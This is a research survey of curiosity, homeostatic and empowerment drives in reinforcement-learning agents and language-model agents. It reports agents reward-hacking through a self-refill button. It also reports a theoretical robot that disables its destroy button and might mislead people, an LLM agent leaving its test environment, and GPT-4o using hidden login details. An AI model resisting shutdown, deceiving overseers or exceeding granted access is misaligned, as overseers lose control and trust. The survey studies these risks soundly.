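The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In most experiments, agents trained for about two billion frames. The table shows average final scores on six games that researchers consider hard to explore, for agents trained with no bonus, with a prediction-error bonus, or with the RND bonus.

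| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND more than tripled the score, while the prediction-error bonus cut it by about five sixths. The agent with the prediction-error bonus kept going back and forth between two rooms. The game software sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so an agent at a doorway could never learn to predict which room it would be in next. Moving between the rooms therefore kept earning the bonus, as watching a noisy television would.

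RND agents passed a version of the persistence test, a check of whether an agent keeps acting on a drive when this no longer helps the task. Once they had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably, they often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus high. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of these agents hadn't finished the level and further exploration could still have earned points, although repeating the same jump many times seems unlikely to have helped.

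The bonus influenced the agent's behaviour only through training here, since the policy network doesn't compute novelty when it picks a move. The researchers didn't switch off the bonus to see whether the skull-jumping would continue. The behaviour shows what training with this bonus favours, but not whether the agent would seek out danger in a new game.

RND also failed at exploration that requires planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works once. To finish, the player must leave two easy doors closed and save two keys for the last two doors. Opening the easy doors gives points immediately, and the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so agents rarely stumbled on the solution.

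### Beyond the hard games

Papers on curiosity bonuses usually reported results on Montezuma's Revenge and a handful of similar games, with different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared the bonuses using the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames for each. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally takes a random one.

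Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge, and the bonuses helped on that game. ε-greedy did poorly, the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and an older bonus based on estimated visit counts reached about 5,000. But on five of six hard games the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy clearly beat them. On easy games the count-based bonus lowered the score in every case but one, while RND and a prediction-error bonus roughly matched ε-greedy. The researchers suspect that much of the apparent progress on hard games came from better learning algorithms.

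This doesn't contradict the results in the table, because those agents trained for about ten times as long with a different algorithm, and Ali Taïga and colleagues left out some techniques that had made RND work well. But a later study that used PPO, as Burda and colleagues did, also found no general benefit. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO with and without RND on 61 Atari games. The estimated probability that adding RND would improve the score on a randomly chosen game was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.52.

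Testing whether the agent gives up task reward therefore gives different answers for different games. On an easy game, a lower score means that it did, but the scores alone don't show whether the agent preferred novelty or a changing extra reward made the game harder to learn.

A designer also can't rely on the rule that easy games need little curiosity. At its standard weight, RND did much worse on James Bond, a game considered easy to explore, than an agent trained on the game score alone. When Chen and colleagues set the weight so that the curiosity and task rewards were about equal in size, RND's score on that game improved substantially, but its score on another game, Yars' Revenge, fell. In a trial without tuning, *Large-Scale Study* had found that a small curiosity bonus helped on four of five games with rare rewards but reduced the average score on Private Eye from about 5,020 to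 3,037.

### Fading the bonus and separating the policies

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus over time. Chen and colleagues tested a version of RND whose bonus weight fell steadily during training, and it did better across the 61 games than RND with a fixed weight. But someone has to choose the schedule in advance. In the game Carnival, the score of an agent with an adjustable weight jumped late in training, just as its weight on curiosity rose again. A schedule that only lowers the weight would have ruled out that rise. Bahrpeyma, who surveys rewards that change during training, also says it is unresolved how fast they can change before learning becomes unstable.

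*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trained many policies with different amounts of curiosity, building on an earlier agent called Never Give Up. Never Give Up combined two novelty signals. One compares each screen with others from the same episode, and the other, based on RND, fades slowly over all of training. The agent used these signals to train a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and gave each an equal share of playing time. This worked well on hard games but badly on some easy ones. In Surround, Never Give Up played about as well as a random policy, while a related agent without the novelty bonus achieved the best possible score.

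Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own weight β on novelty and its own discount factor. The policies with the highest β have short time horizons, and those that mainly pursue score have much longer ones. At the start of each episode, a controller chooses which policy will play. It usually picks one that has earned high game scores in recent episodes, ignoring novelty rewards, but sometimes picks at random to keep testing the others. A policy with a high β might therefore get most of the playing time early on, when it is the only one finding points, and lose it once another policy has learned to collect them.

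In effect, the controller continually tests how much the novelty drive reduces task reward, by trying several drive weights (β) and comparing the task reward that results. The agent may still end up with a drive, because a policy with a positive β can win the comparison. Such a policy keeps seeking novelty, since it chooses moves by adding its expected task reward to β times its expected novelty reward. The controller only ensures that the agent has lost little task reward this way compared with its other policies.

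Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Its separate policies explain only part of this result. The researchers also split the network that estimates future reward into one part for the score and one for novelty, which made training more stable, and they changed how far back the agent could trace the causes of a reward. Agent57 also needed a great deal of training. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it scored about 3,100 on the game Alien after a billion frames and about 252,900 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, scored about 83,700 after one billion frames.

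### EIPO: curiosity at no cost to the task

Chen and colleagues developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a training method that maximizes the sum of task reward and curiosity reward, subject to the constraint that the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone.

Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so EIPO trains two policies side by side. One tries to maximise task reward only. The other, the mixed policy, tries to maximise

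(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

where α is a number that the algorithm adjusts and never lets fall below zero. In the notation of the earlier formula, the drive's weight β is 1/(1 + α), so a higher α means less curiosity. Training alternates between two stages:

- The mixed policy plays, and the task-only policy learns from what happened. It can therefore profit from places that only a curious agent would have found.
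- The task-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from what happened.

The algorithm changes stage when the current one stops producing improvement. After each turn of the second stage, it compares the task reward of the two policies and updates α:

new α = old α − step size × (mixed policy's task reward − task-only policy's task reward)

Suppose α is 1, the mixed policy scores 80 and the task-only policy scores 100. With a step size of 0.01, α rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and the drive's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. If the mixed policy were ahead by 20, α would fall to 0.8 and the weight would rise to about 0.56. In practice the algorithm estimates the score difference from one policy's games. This estimate is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far an update can move them apart.

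A small test of this adjustment used a simple map where an agent could earn 1 point per step at a spot near the top. A corridor at the bottom contained dots that changed position every episode and so never became familiar. Plain RND drew agents to the corridor, and they did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first half a million steps while the agent explored, levelled off when the agent found the points, and then rose.

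On the 61 Atari games, the estimated probability that EIPO would beat training on the score alone was 0.65, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.67. The probability that it would beat the fading bonus was 0.59. EIPO also did better than RND when Chen and colleagues searched for the best fixed weight on each of a few games. On the games where curiosity helps most, EIPO's average was slightly above plain RND's, but the confidence intervals were very wide and overlapped almost entirely. So the main gain was that curiosity no longer lowered the agent's score on games that didn't need it. The improvement was less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with a prediction-error bonus.

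EIPO's guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the constraint compares the mixed policy with the task-only policy the algorithm has trained so far. If that policy is poor, the mixed policy can be just as poor. The constraint also doesn't limit curiosity that doesn't reduce task reward. A household robot that met it perfectly would tidy the room as well as any other robot, but could then spend the whole evening exploring the drawer, acting on a drive that the owner's request doesn't mention. It could also gather resources, if doing so didn't reduce its tidying.

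### Which kinds of curiosity last

Most of these experiments used one or two bonuses. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six in randomly generated worlds, most of which had 100 states arranged as corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in some an action could send the agent to a random neighbouring state. The agents learned a model of their world and planned every step using their current intrinsic reward.

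The researchers hid a task reward in these worlds and measured how long the agents took to reach it. Agents that sought information gain were the fastest to find a reward that was there from the start. They were also the fastest to reach one that appeared after 2,000 steps at an announced location, because they had learned the most accurate map. When the late reward was not announced, novelty-seekers found it soonest, since they kept visiting every state about equally often. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty did nearly as well as the best agent in all three cases. Empowerment-seekers explored badly, because places they knew nothing about looked uncontrollable to them.

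How well each agent explored depended heavily on the structure of the world. In worlds where many actions led back to the same trap, the novelty-seeker did well because it avoided familiar places, while an agent driven to try every action kept falling in. In a maze with many branches, the novelty-seeker missed whole branches because it chose states it knew were rarely visited over actions it had never tried.

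Gruaz and colleagues also came close to testing persistence alone. They let agents explore for 10,000 steps, or gave them a perfect model at the start, and recorded where they spent their time once there was little or nothing left to learn. Agents rewarded for surprise spent much of their time in the room with random outcomes. Agents rewarded for information gain received almost no reward and drifted towards acting at random. Agents rewarded for novelty kept visiting all parts of the environment. Their reward depended on each state's share of all visits, so it never runs out, unlike a bonus of 1/N.

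An information-gain drive is therefore the least likely of the three to remain a second goal, which agrees with the proofs about ideal agents. The simulations don't measure how much task reward an agent loses because of these drives, since no agent had to choose between curiosity and a known task reward. In the case where the location was announced, the researchers themselves switched the agent to the task reward.

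Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes two other recent studies of the same question. In *Minding Motivation* (2025), Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how bonuses for rare states, variety and curiosity change the behaviour of PPO agents in small grid worlds. They found that a correction designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged reduced some of the reward hacking, meaning behaviour that collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), Viteri and colleagues constructed an environment where maximising any of four standard rewards, including information gain, is a needlessly poor way to acquire information, because another policy does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. Information gain, the drive that fades most reliably, can therefore still guide learning badly in some environments.

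### Why a drive with a limit might be safer

The screen in the earlier example was dangerous because it gave reward at every step, forever. A homeostatic drive seems to avoid this, since a robot with a full battery gets no reward from more charging. Metoyer cites a proposal by Pihlakas and Pyykkö to give agents bounded, homeostatic objectives because these offer less incentive for extreme actions.

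Metoyer's version makes the limit exact. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little on every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive is the sum of the squares,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Relieving a need earns reward, and growing hungrier loses it. Suppose one need grows from 0 to 0.5 over many steps and the agent then relieves it completely. The growth cost 0.25 and the relief pays 0.25, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle. Apart from details of discounting and the last step, this is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, so over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the drive at the start minus the drive at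 the end, and the agent can never collect more than the 0.75 it started with, whatever it does.

The cap does block one kind of exploitation, in which the drive's reward outweighs the task's. For comparison, Metoyer gave agents a fixed, uncapped bonus for every pick-up or door movement, with no penalty for growing needs. All 20 agents ended up repeating the rewarded actions, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of bonus per episode, while the task reward was at most 1. The capped drive can't outweigh the task, because finishing the task quickly earns more than 0.75.

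### Agents that could refill themselves

Metoyer then gave the agent a form of wireheading, an action that set all three needs to zero at once, much as a drug might relieve hunger without food.

Metoyer trained PPO agents in two small mazes, with 20 random starts per setting. DoorKey, which Forbes and colleagues had used to test their bonuses, has a key and a locked door. In KeyCorridor, an agent must unlock a door with a key and pick up a ball. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training. In DoorKey, agents that could reset their needs solved 2 of 80 runs, while matched agents that couldn't solved 71 of 80. In KeyCorridor, agents that could reset their needs solved none of their 20 runs, and the matched agents solved all 20.

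These agents failed the cost test badly, even though the reward they trained on favoured finishing the task. Metoyer calculated that, on 200 DoorKey layouts, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and also finished the task would get a total discounted reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents got about 0.7, nearly all of it from the satisfaction signal.

The agents' choices were close to random, so they did not look fixated on the reset button either. With seven actions, a random agent would press the button on 14% of steps. The agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps in two of the four DoorKey settings, and on 19% and 27% in the other two, where needs grew faster. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse. These results are much weaker evidence for a second terminal goal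 than the word "wireheading" suggests, and they are a clear case of an agent losing task reward because it has learned badly.

Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts nearly at random will press the button often enough to keep its needs low. The trained agents already got 93–96% of the maximum reward from the signal, so they had little more to gain from it, and the reward for reaching the goal was rare. PPO also rescales the rewards in each batch of experience, so the frequent small rewards for relief may have outweighed the occasional reward for success. The logs are consistent with this explanation, since almost every agent reached the goal by chance early in training but very few learned to do it reliably.

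Metoyer compared the satisfaction signal with no signal on DoorKey with this rescaling switched on. Agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Agents with the signal but no button solved all 20, and agents with both solved 1. Metoyer claims only for this setting that a self-refillable signal is worse than none, because without the rescaling even the task-only agents solved no runs. The KeyCorridor counts are also consistent with this claim, though, since task-only agents solved all 20 runs there.

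Charging for the button restored the task. Each press subtracted a fixed price from the reward:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, seven of the agents still pressed at least once per episode, but every one solved the task. Metoyer had recorded a prediction that only about three would still press. Of the study's 23 advance hypotheses, 9 failed. The penalty result is encouraging for a designer who knows which action is cheating and can penalize it. The penalty would not apply to an agent that found its own way to fake satisfaction.

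Even without the button, many agents in DoorKey kept dropping the key and picking it up again when needs grew quickly. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 did so. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In replays of agents trained at a slightly faster rate, the satisfaction signal came to less than −1 per episode. The habit served neither the task nor the drive as a whole. It disappeared when Metoyer switched off the rescaling, and in KeyCorridor almost every agent gave it up during training.

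The drive didn't help much with exploration either. Most of its benefit came from the needs to pick things up and open doors, which in DoorKey amount to hints about the solution. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster, compared with 17 for an ordinary novelty bonus.

These results come from two small mazes and essentially one configuration of one learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that controls how random PPO's choices stay, which could matter a lot because the failure consists of acting at random. The calculations also suggest that an agent that planned well under the same reward would instead press the button once or twice and then go for the goal.

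## Experiments with agents rewarded for control

Agents rewarded for empowerment explored badly in simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, where the aim was to find a hidden task reward. Other researchers have removed the task and rewarded agents only for control, so their experiments show what behavior the drive produces on its own.

### Poles and staircases

An early test used a pole hinged to the top of a cart, a standard setup in control engineering. The agent can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and engineers normally reward it for keeping the pole upright. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) gave it no such goal. Before each move, their agent calculated, for both possible pushes, how much the ten pushes that followed could influence the pole's angle. It then chose the push that left it with more influence.

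The agent balanced the pole. It can still tip an upright pole in either direction, but once the pole has tipped too far, it falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let agents rebuild their surroundings. Each agent occupied a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks, with earth filling the lowest five layers. It could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. Before every action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each possible next state and counted how many different places it could reach.

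The agents' bodies determined what they built. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent treated blocks as obstacles and cleared them away. An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, since it could never get out of a hole. Its empowerment estimate still included all the places it could reach by digging, so it kept that option open without using it.

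The climbing agent and the flying agent each ended up with a world in which it had more empowerment than the other would have had. An agent driven to increase its own control can therefore make a shared place worse for others, even if that drive has nothing to do with them.

### Empowerment in a survival game

Both of these agents had a perfect model of a tiny world and used the drive in planning every action. These calculations quickly become impractical in larger worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate empowerment by training two policies together.

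One policy learns a set of skills, each a way of behaving that it adopts when given a particular code. A separate network, the classifier, is given the agent's starting state and a later state, and predicts which code the agent received. If it can identify the code, different skills must lead to different outcomes, so the agent has a lot of control from that starting point. With 16 equally likely skills, if the classifier can always identify the right one, the agent has at least log₂ 16 = 4 bits of influence. If it can only narrow the choice to eight, that minimum is 1 bit. The real method applies the same idea to a continuous range of codes.

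The other policy learns to reach states where many skills are available. Its reward is the average score that the skill policy expects from the current state, estimated from eight randomly chosen skills. During training, this policy moves the agent first, then one skill takes over from there. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering power and then spending it. When they trained the two policies separately from the same starting point, the agent no longer reliably reached places where it had much control.

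In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball, the robot's behavior depended heavily on how the designer defined control. When the researchers rewarded control over all 42 numbers describing the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, from where it could go in any direction. When they rewarded control over only the ball's position, it walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions.

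The largest test was in Crafter, a game where the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method without a task reward had unlocked about 5.5 after the same number of steps. However, the new method also used about 900 million simulated steps to train its classifier, which are not included in the billion. The achievement count also covers the whole episode, but the power-gathering policy controls only the first 100 steps, and a skill controls up to 900 steps after that.

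More achievements didn't always mean more empowerment. The reward for skills includes a term that makes it a valid estimate of empowerment but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues left this term out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. Agents trained with the term throughout unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents trained entirely without it unlocked more than nine, the most of any version, but their scores were no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

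The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools with it. It also learned to avoid and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear, which the researchers call building a house. They did not reward any of these behaviours directly, but an agent loses all empowerment when it dies, so rewarding empowerment also encourages survival.

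For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a reward of 1 for each step it survived. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. This suggests that empowerment leads an agent to acquire tools and resources as well as to survive, although the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

The designers influenced these results by rewarding agents only for control over their inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for controlling its health might learn skills for damaging it. That was sensible, but it makes the gathering less surprising, since an agent can do more with a fuller inventory. Placing a table or a plant also uses up materials, so some of the building may be a by-product of controlling the inventory rather than a plan for shelter. The main examples all come from one of five training runs. Selected episodes from the other four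 also show agents placing blocks, but they don't show how often an agent builds a house.

While it plays, the agent picks the action that its power-gathering network predicts will lead to the most empowerment reward. The network learned to make these predictions during training, so the agent doesn't recalculate its empowerment as it plays. The drive therefore still affects the agent's choices after training, but the predictions could be wrong in an unfamiliar world.

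### Assistants that empower their user

Yuqing Du and colleagues in 2020, and Vivek Myers and colleagues in 2024, developed assistants that are rewarded for increasing a person's empowerment instead of their own. Such an assistant doesn't need to guess what the person wants. For example, it can clear a path without knowing where the person is heading, because a clear path lets them reach more places.

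Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant that empowers one person affects someone else nearby. Their simulated 5 × 5 grids contained a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that kept changing. The assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, which is the influence of the actions a person actually takes, rather than the most influence they could have. It looked three steps ahead and received no reward for anything that happened to the bystander.

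The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that inferred the user's current goal and helped with it. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost influence in 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
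|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two assistants in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are very unlikely to be. The empowerment assistant, which had the more open-ended drive, did less harm than the goal-inferring assistant, which pursued a specific goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. If this is right, part of its advantage comes from how the researchers calculated empowerment.

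It still caused harm of its own. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, which the goal-inferring assistant didn't do. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user had nothing to gain from moving it. The measure counts this failure to help as disempowerment because it compares the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

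Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. For example, the trained assistant might make ten more choices than the random one that help the user but take at least 0.2 bits each from the bystander. Those extra choices take at least 2 bits in total. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off overall. The theorem is little more than simple arithmetic, but it explains why two assistants can have different effects in the same room, since the harm depends on how often an assistant makes such choices and not only on whether the room allows them.

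To protect the bystander, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much each person's control should count, and the user's request doesn't determine that.

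### Robots that manage human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a more elaborate answer. Their robot has no task reward and never tries to learn what anyone currently wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability V that the person could achieve each one. The person's power is then

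W = log₂ (sum of V² over all the possible goals)

Squaring V favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each outcome has a probability of 0.5 once its toss is chosen. That squares to 0.25, so the person has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

When there are several people, the robot tries to keep the sum of their 2⁻ᵂ values low, so it gains most by helping those with the least power. Suppose two people have one bit of power each, which makes the sum 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1. Giving the other person more power can't make up for this, because the total will always be above 1.

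This protection gets weaker in a larger group. With three people at one bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one person drops to zero and the other two rise to three bits, the sum falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so the robot would make the trade. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes a setting that helps keep gains by more people from outweighing the loss of one person's last choice, but the designer has to choose its value. Their later paper derives much of the formula from explicit principles, including that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement and that adding an all-powerful person to the group should make no difference.

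The two papers contain only one experiment, a small one from 2025. A simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot was not told this. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. A robot rewarded for its own control might also open the door, but its reward would give it no particular reason to step aside.

The rest is analysis of simple models. Some of the predicted behaviour would suit a household robot. It would avoid offering its owner too many options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. With one plausible setting for human error, the best number of options is about six, whereas a robot maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

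The robot would also sometimes check an order. Suppose the owner makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By the formula in the 2026 paper, the owner's score for getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once.

Other predictions are more worrying. If the robot can disable its pause button or its destroy button, then in most versions of the model it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects people to press it too often or if they rely on the robot too much. The more useful the robot is, the stronger its reason to resist being switched off.

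The robot resists because it can't help anyone once it has gone, not because it values its own operation, but its owner would still find that the button didn't work. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot might mislead people about what others will do if this helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it could understand. They aren't sure that all of this would be undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased total human power as they measure it. But it is uncertain whether that measure captures what people care about. They allow for this by having the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the design.

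A drive for human power can also conflict with an instruction. An owner who wants to stop drinking might tell the robot to lock the drinks cabinet and throw away the key. This would permanently remove an option, so the robot would have a reason to hesitate. The model suggests that a robot would eventually obey an irreversible order, since otherwise the owner wouldn't really have that choice. But the robot would weigh the order against later options, so the owner can't predict its decision from the request alone.

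### How much control language models have

Researchers can also measure empowerment in agents that nobody trained to seek it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, using agents that play text games, browse websites and use software tools, to find out whether how much control an agent has predicts how well it does its tasks.

EELMA estimates how much influence an agent's actions have by training two predictors on records of what the agent saw and did. One predicts what the agent will see later from what it sees now, and the other is also given the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the agent has. The method converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation count as nearly the same. In small games where the researchers could calculate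 the true values, the estimates followed them closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

Empowerment usually rose and fell with task success. When the researchers stopped telling models to reason step by step, estimated empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and performance fell too. They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now well behind the leading models, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with task reward. In the fourth, a shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating the site. With all areas pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

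Some agents had a lot of influence that didn't help with their tasks. On the simulated Reddit site, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts. This raised its empowerment score by giving it many places to go, but it did badly at the tasks. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, where no model completed more than 7% of the tasks, smaller models had higher empowerment scores than larger ones because they kept inventing invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. In a similar job for an airline, where models completed about 30% of the tasks, empowerment rose with model size.

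Song and colleagues also tested whether the empowerment measure could detect when an agent gains access to something. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page. In 137 of 182 attempts, GPT-4o found them and logged in. Typing valid login details scored clearly higher (0.268 bits on average) than typing invalid ones (−0.094). True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure partly reflects estimation error.

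A monitor could use such jumps to flag an agent that is gaining access it shouldn't have, but the jumps don't show that the agent has a drive for control. GPT-4o had to log in to do its assigned tasks, so an agent without such a drive would have had the same reason to look for the password.

### Control as a means or an end

The agents in Crafter gathered resources with no task to use them on, so the gathering must have served the drive for control. But control was the only thing they had to pursue, and none of these papers tested whether they would have kept gathering at the expense of a user's task. The language models had tasks but no added drive for control, and the agents trained to increase their own or other people's control had no separate task reward.

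Such an experiment could use the same game. A user might ask for one sapling to be planted and nothing more. The experimenter would train several agents on this task with different weights on empowerment, including zero, until all of them could do it. Otherwise an agent without the drive might gather less only because it had explored less. If the agents with the drive kept collecting wood and making tools after planting the sapling, they would be gathering control that the task didn't require.

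A sharper version of the experiment would follow the off-switch example. It would offer the agent a task reward for giving up control, for instance by discarding its tools or ending the episode at the user's request, and test whether the agent refuses. The experimenter could also train an agent with the empowerment reward, then briefly retrain its policy on the task reward alone. If the agent still kept its tools, removing the empowerment reward would not have been enough to stop the behaviour.

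## Robots and language models that take instructions in words

No agent in those experiments had to weigh a drive for control against a user's request. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (July 2026), Tinker, Doya and Tani gave simulated robots commands in words and also rewarded some of them for curiosity. They wanted to know how children learn to understand so much language from so few examples.

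### A robot that hears commands

Each robot looks like a truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. At the start of a trial it faces two objects and receives a command made up of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robots practised 60, and the researchers kept the other 120 to test whether the robots could follow new combinations. A trial ends after 30 steps, or earlier if the robot carries out the command and earns the task reward.

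A second voice names whatever the robot achieves. If the robot is told to watch the red pillar but pushes a green pole forward instead, it gets no task reward. It still hears "push forward green pole", so it can learn language from actions that don't match the command.

The robot learns using three neural networks. The first, the forward model, predicts what the robot will see, feel and hear next. It estimates the situation before each observation and revises that estimate afterwards, and the size of the revision is the curiosity reward. In *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, the researchers' institute, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the example of someone who bites into a small dark square expecting chocolate but tastes liquorice, and so has to make a large revision.

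The second network, the actor, chooses the robot's movements. The third, the critic, estimates how much total reward will follow them, where each step's reward is

task reward + η × size of the belief revision + α × randomness of the movement

Here η does the same job as β in the earlier formula. The forward model learns to keep belief revisions small, while the actor learns to make them large, so the robot keeps moving towards things its model has not yet learned. Tinker, Doya and Tani's 2025 preprint of the same title lists a separate η for each sense. The feedback voice has its own η of 0.3, so the robot earns reward for making the voice say something the robot didn't expect.

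These robots use the drive only as a training target, unlike planners based on active inference. The actor learns which movements have tended to bring reward, then makes them without calculating how much it would learn from them.

### Faster learning, and some play

After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with curiosity about all their senses carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, and robots without curiosity carried out 41%. When Tinker and colleagues gave the robots without curiosity another 60,000 rounds, they reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time, but the robots could generalise without it. Curiosity also wasn't enough on its own, because when a smaller vocabulary allowed only 48 commands and the robots again practised a third of them, the curious robots carried out only 29% of the new ones.

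Midway through training, the curious robots often did things unrelated to the command, such as knocking objects over, which was not part of any command. Tinker told OIST that this was his favourite part, since "we didn't tell the robot to play around like a child". He thinks that curiosity reinforced the play and that the play helped the robots learn language. The idea that play helped with language fits the set-up well, because the robots can learn language from the feedback voice after many of their stray pushes.

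The first is plausible but less certain. The researchers illustrate the play with a video and don't report how often it happened, or whether robots without curiosity did it less. Half-trained robots were also bad at the task. In one test, a half-trained robot saw only the first moment of a trial and then had to rely on its own predictions. It wandered about and looked at an object that didn't exist. All the robots also earned reward for random movement, which could knock things over too.

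### Did curiosity cost any success?

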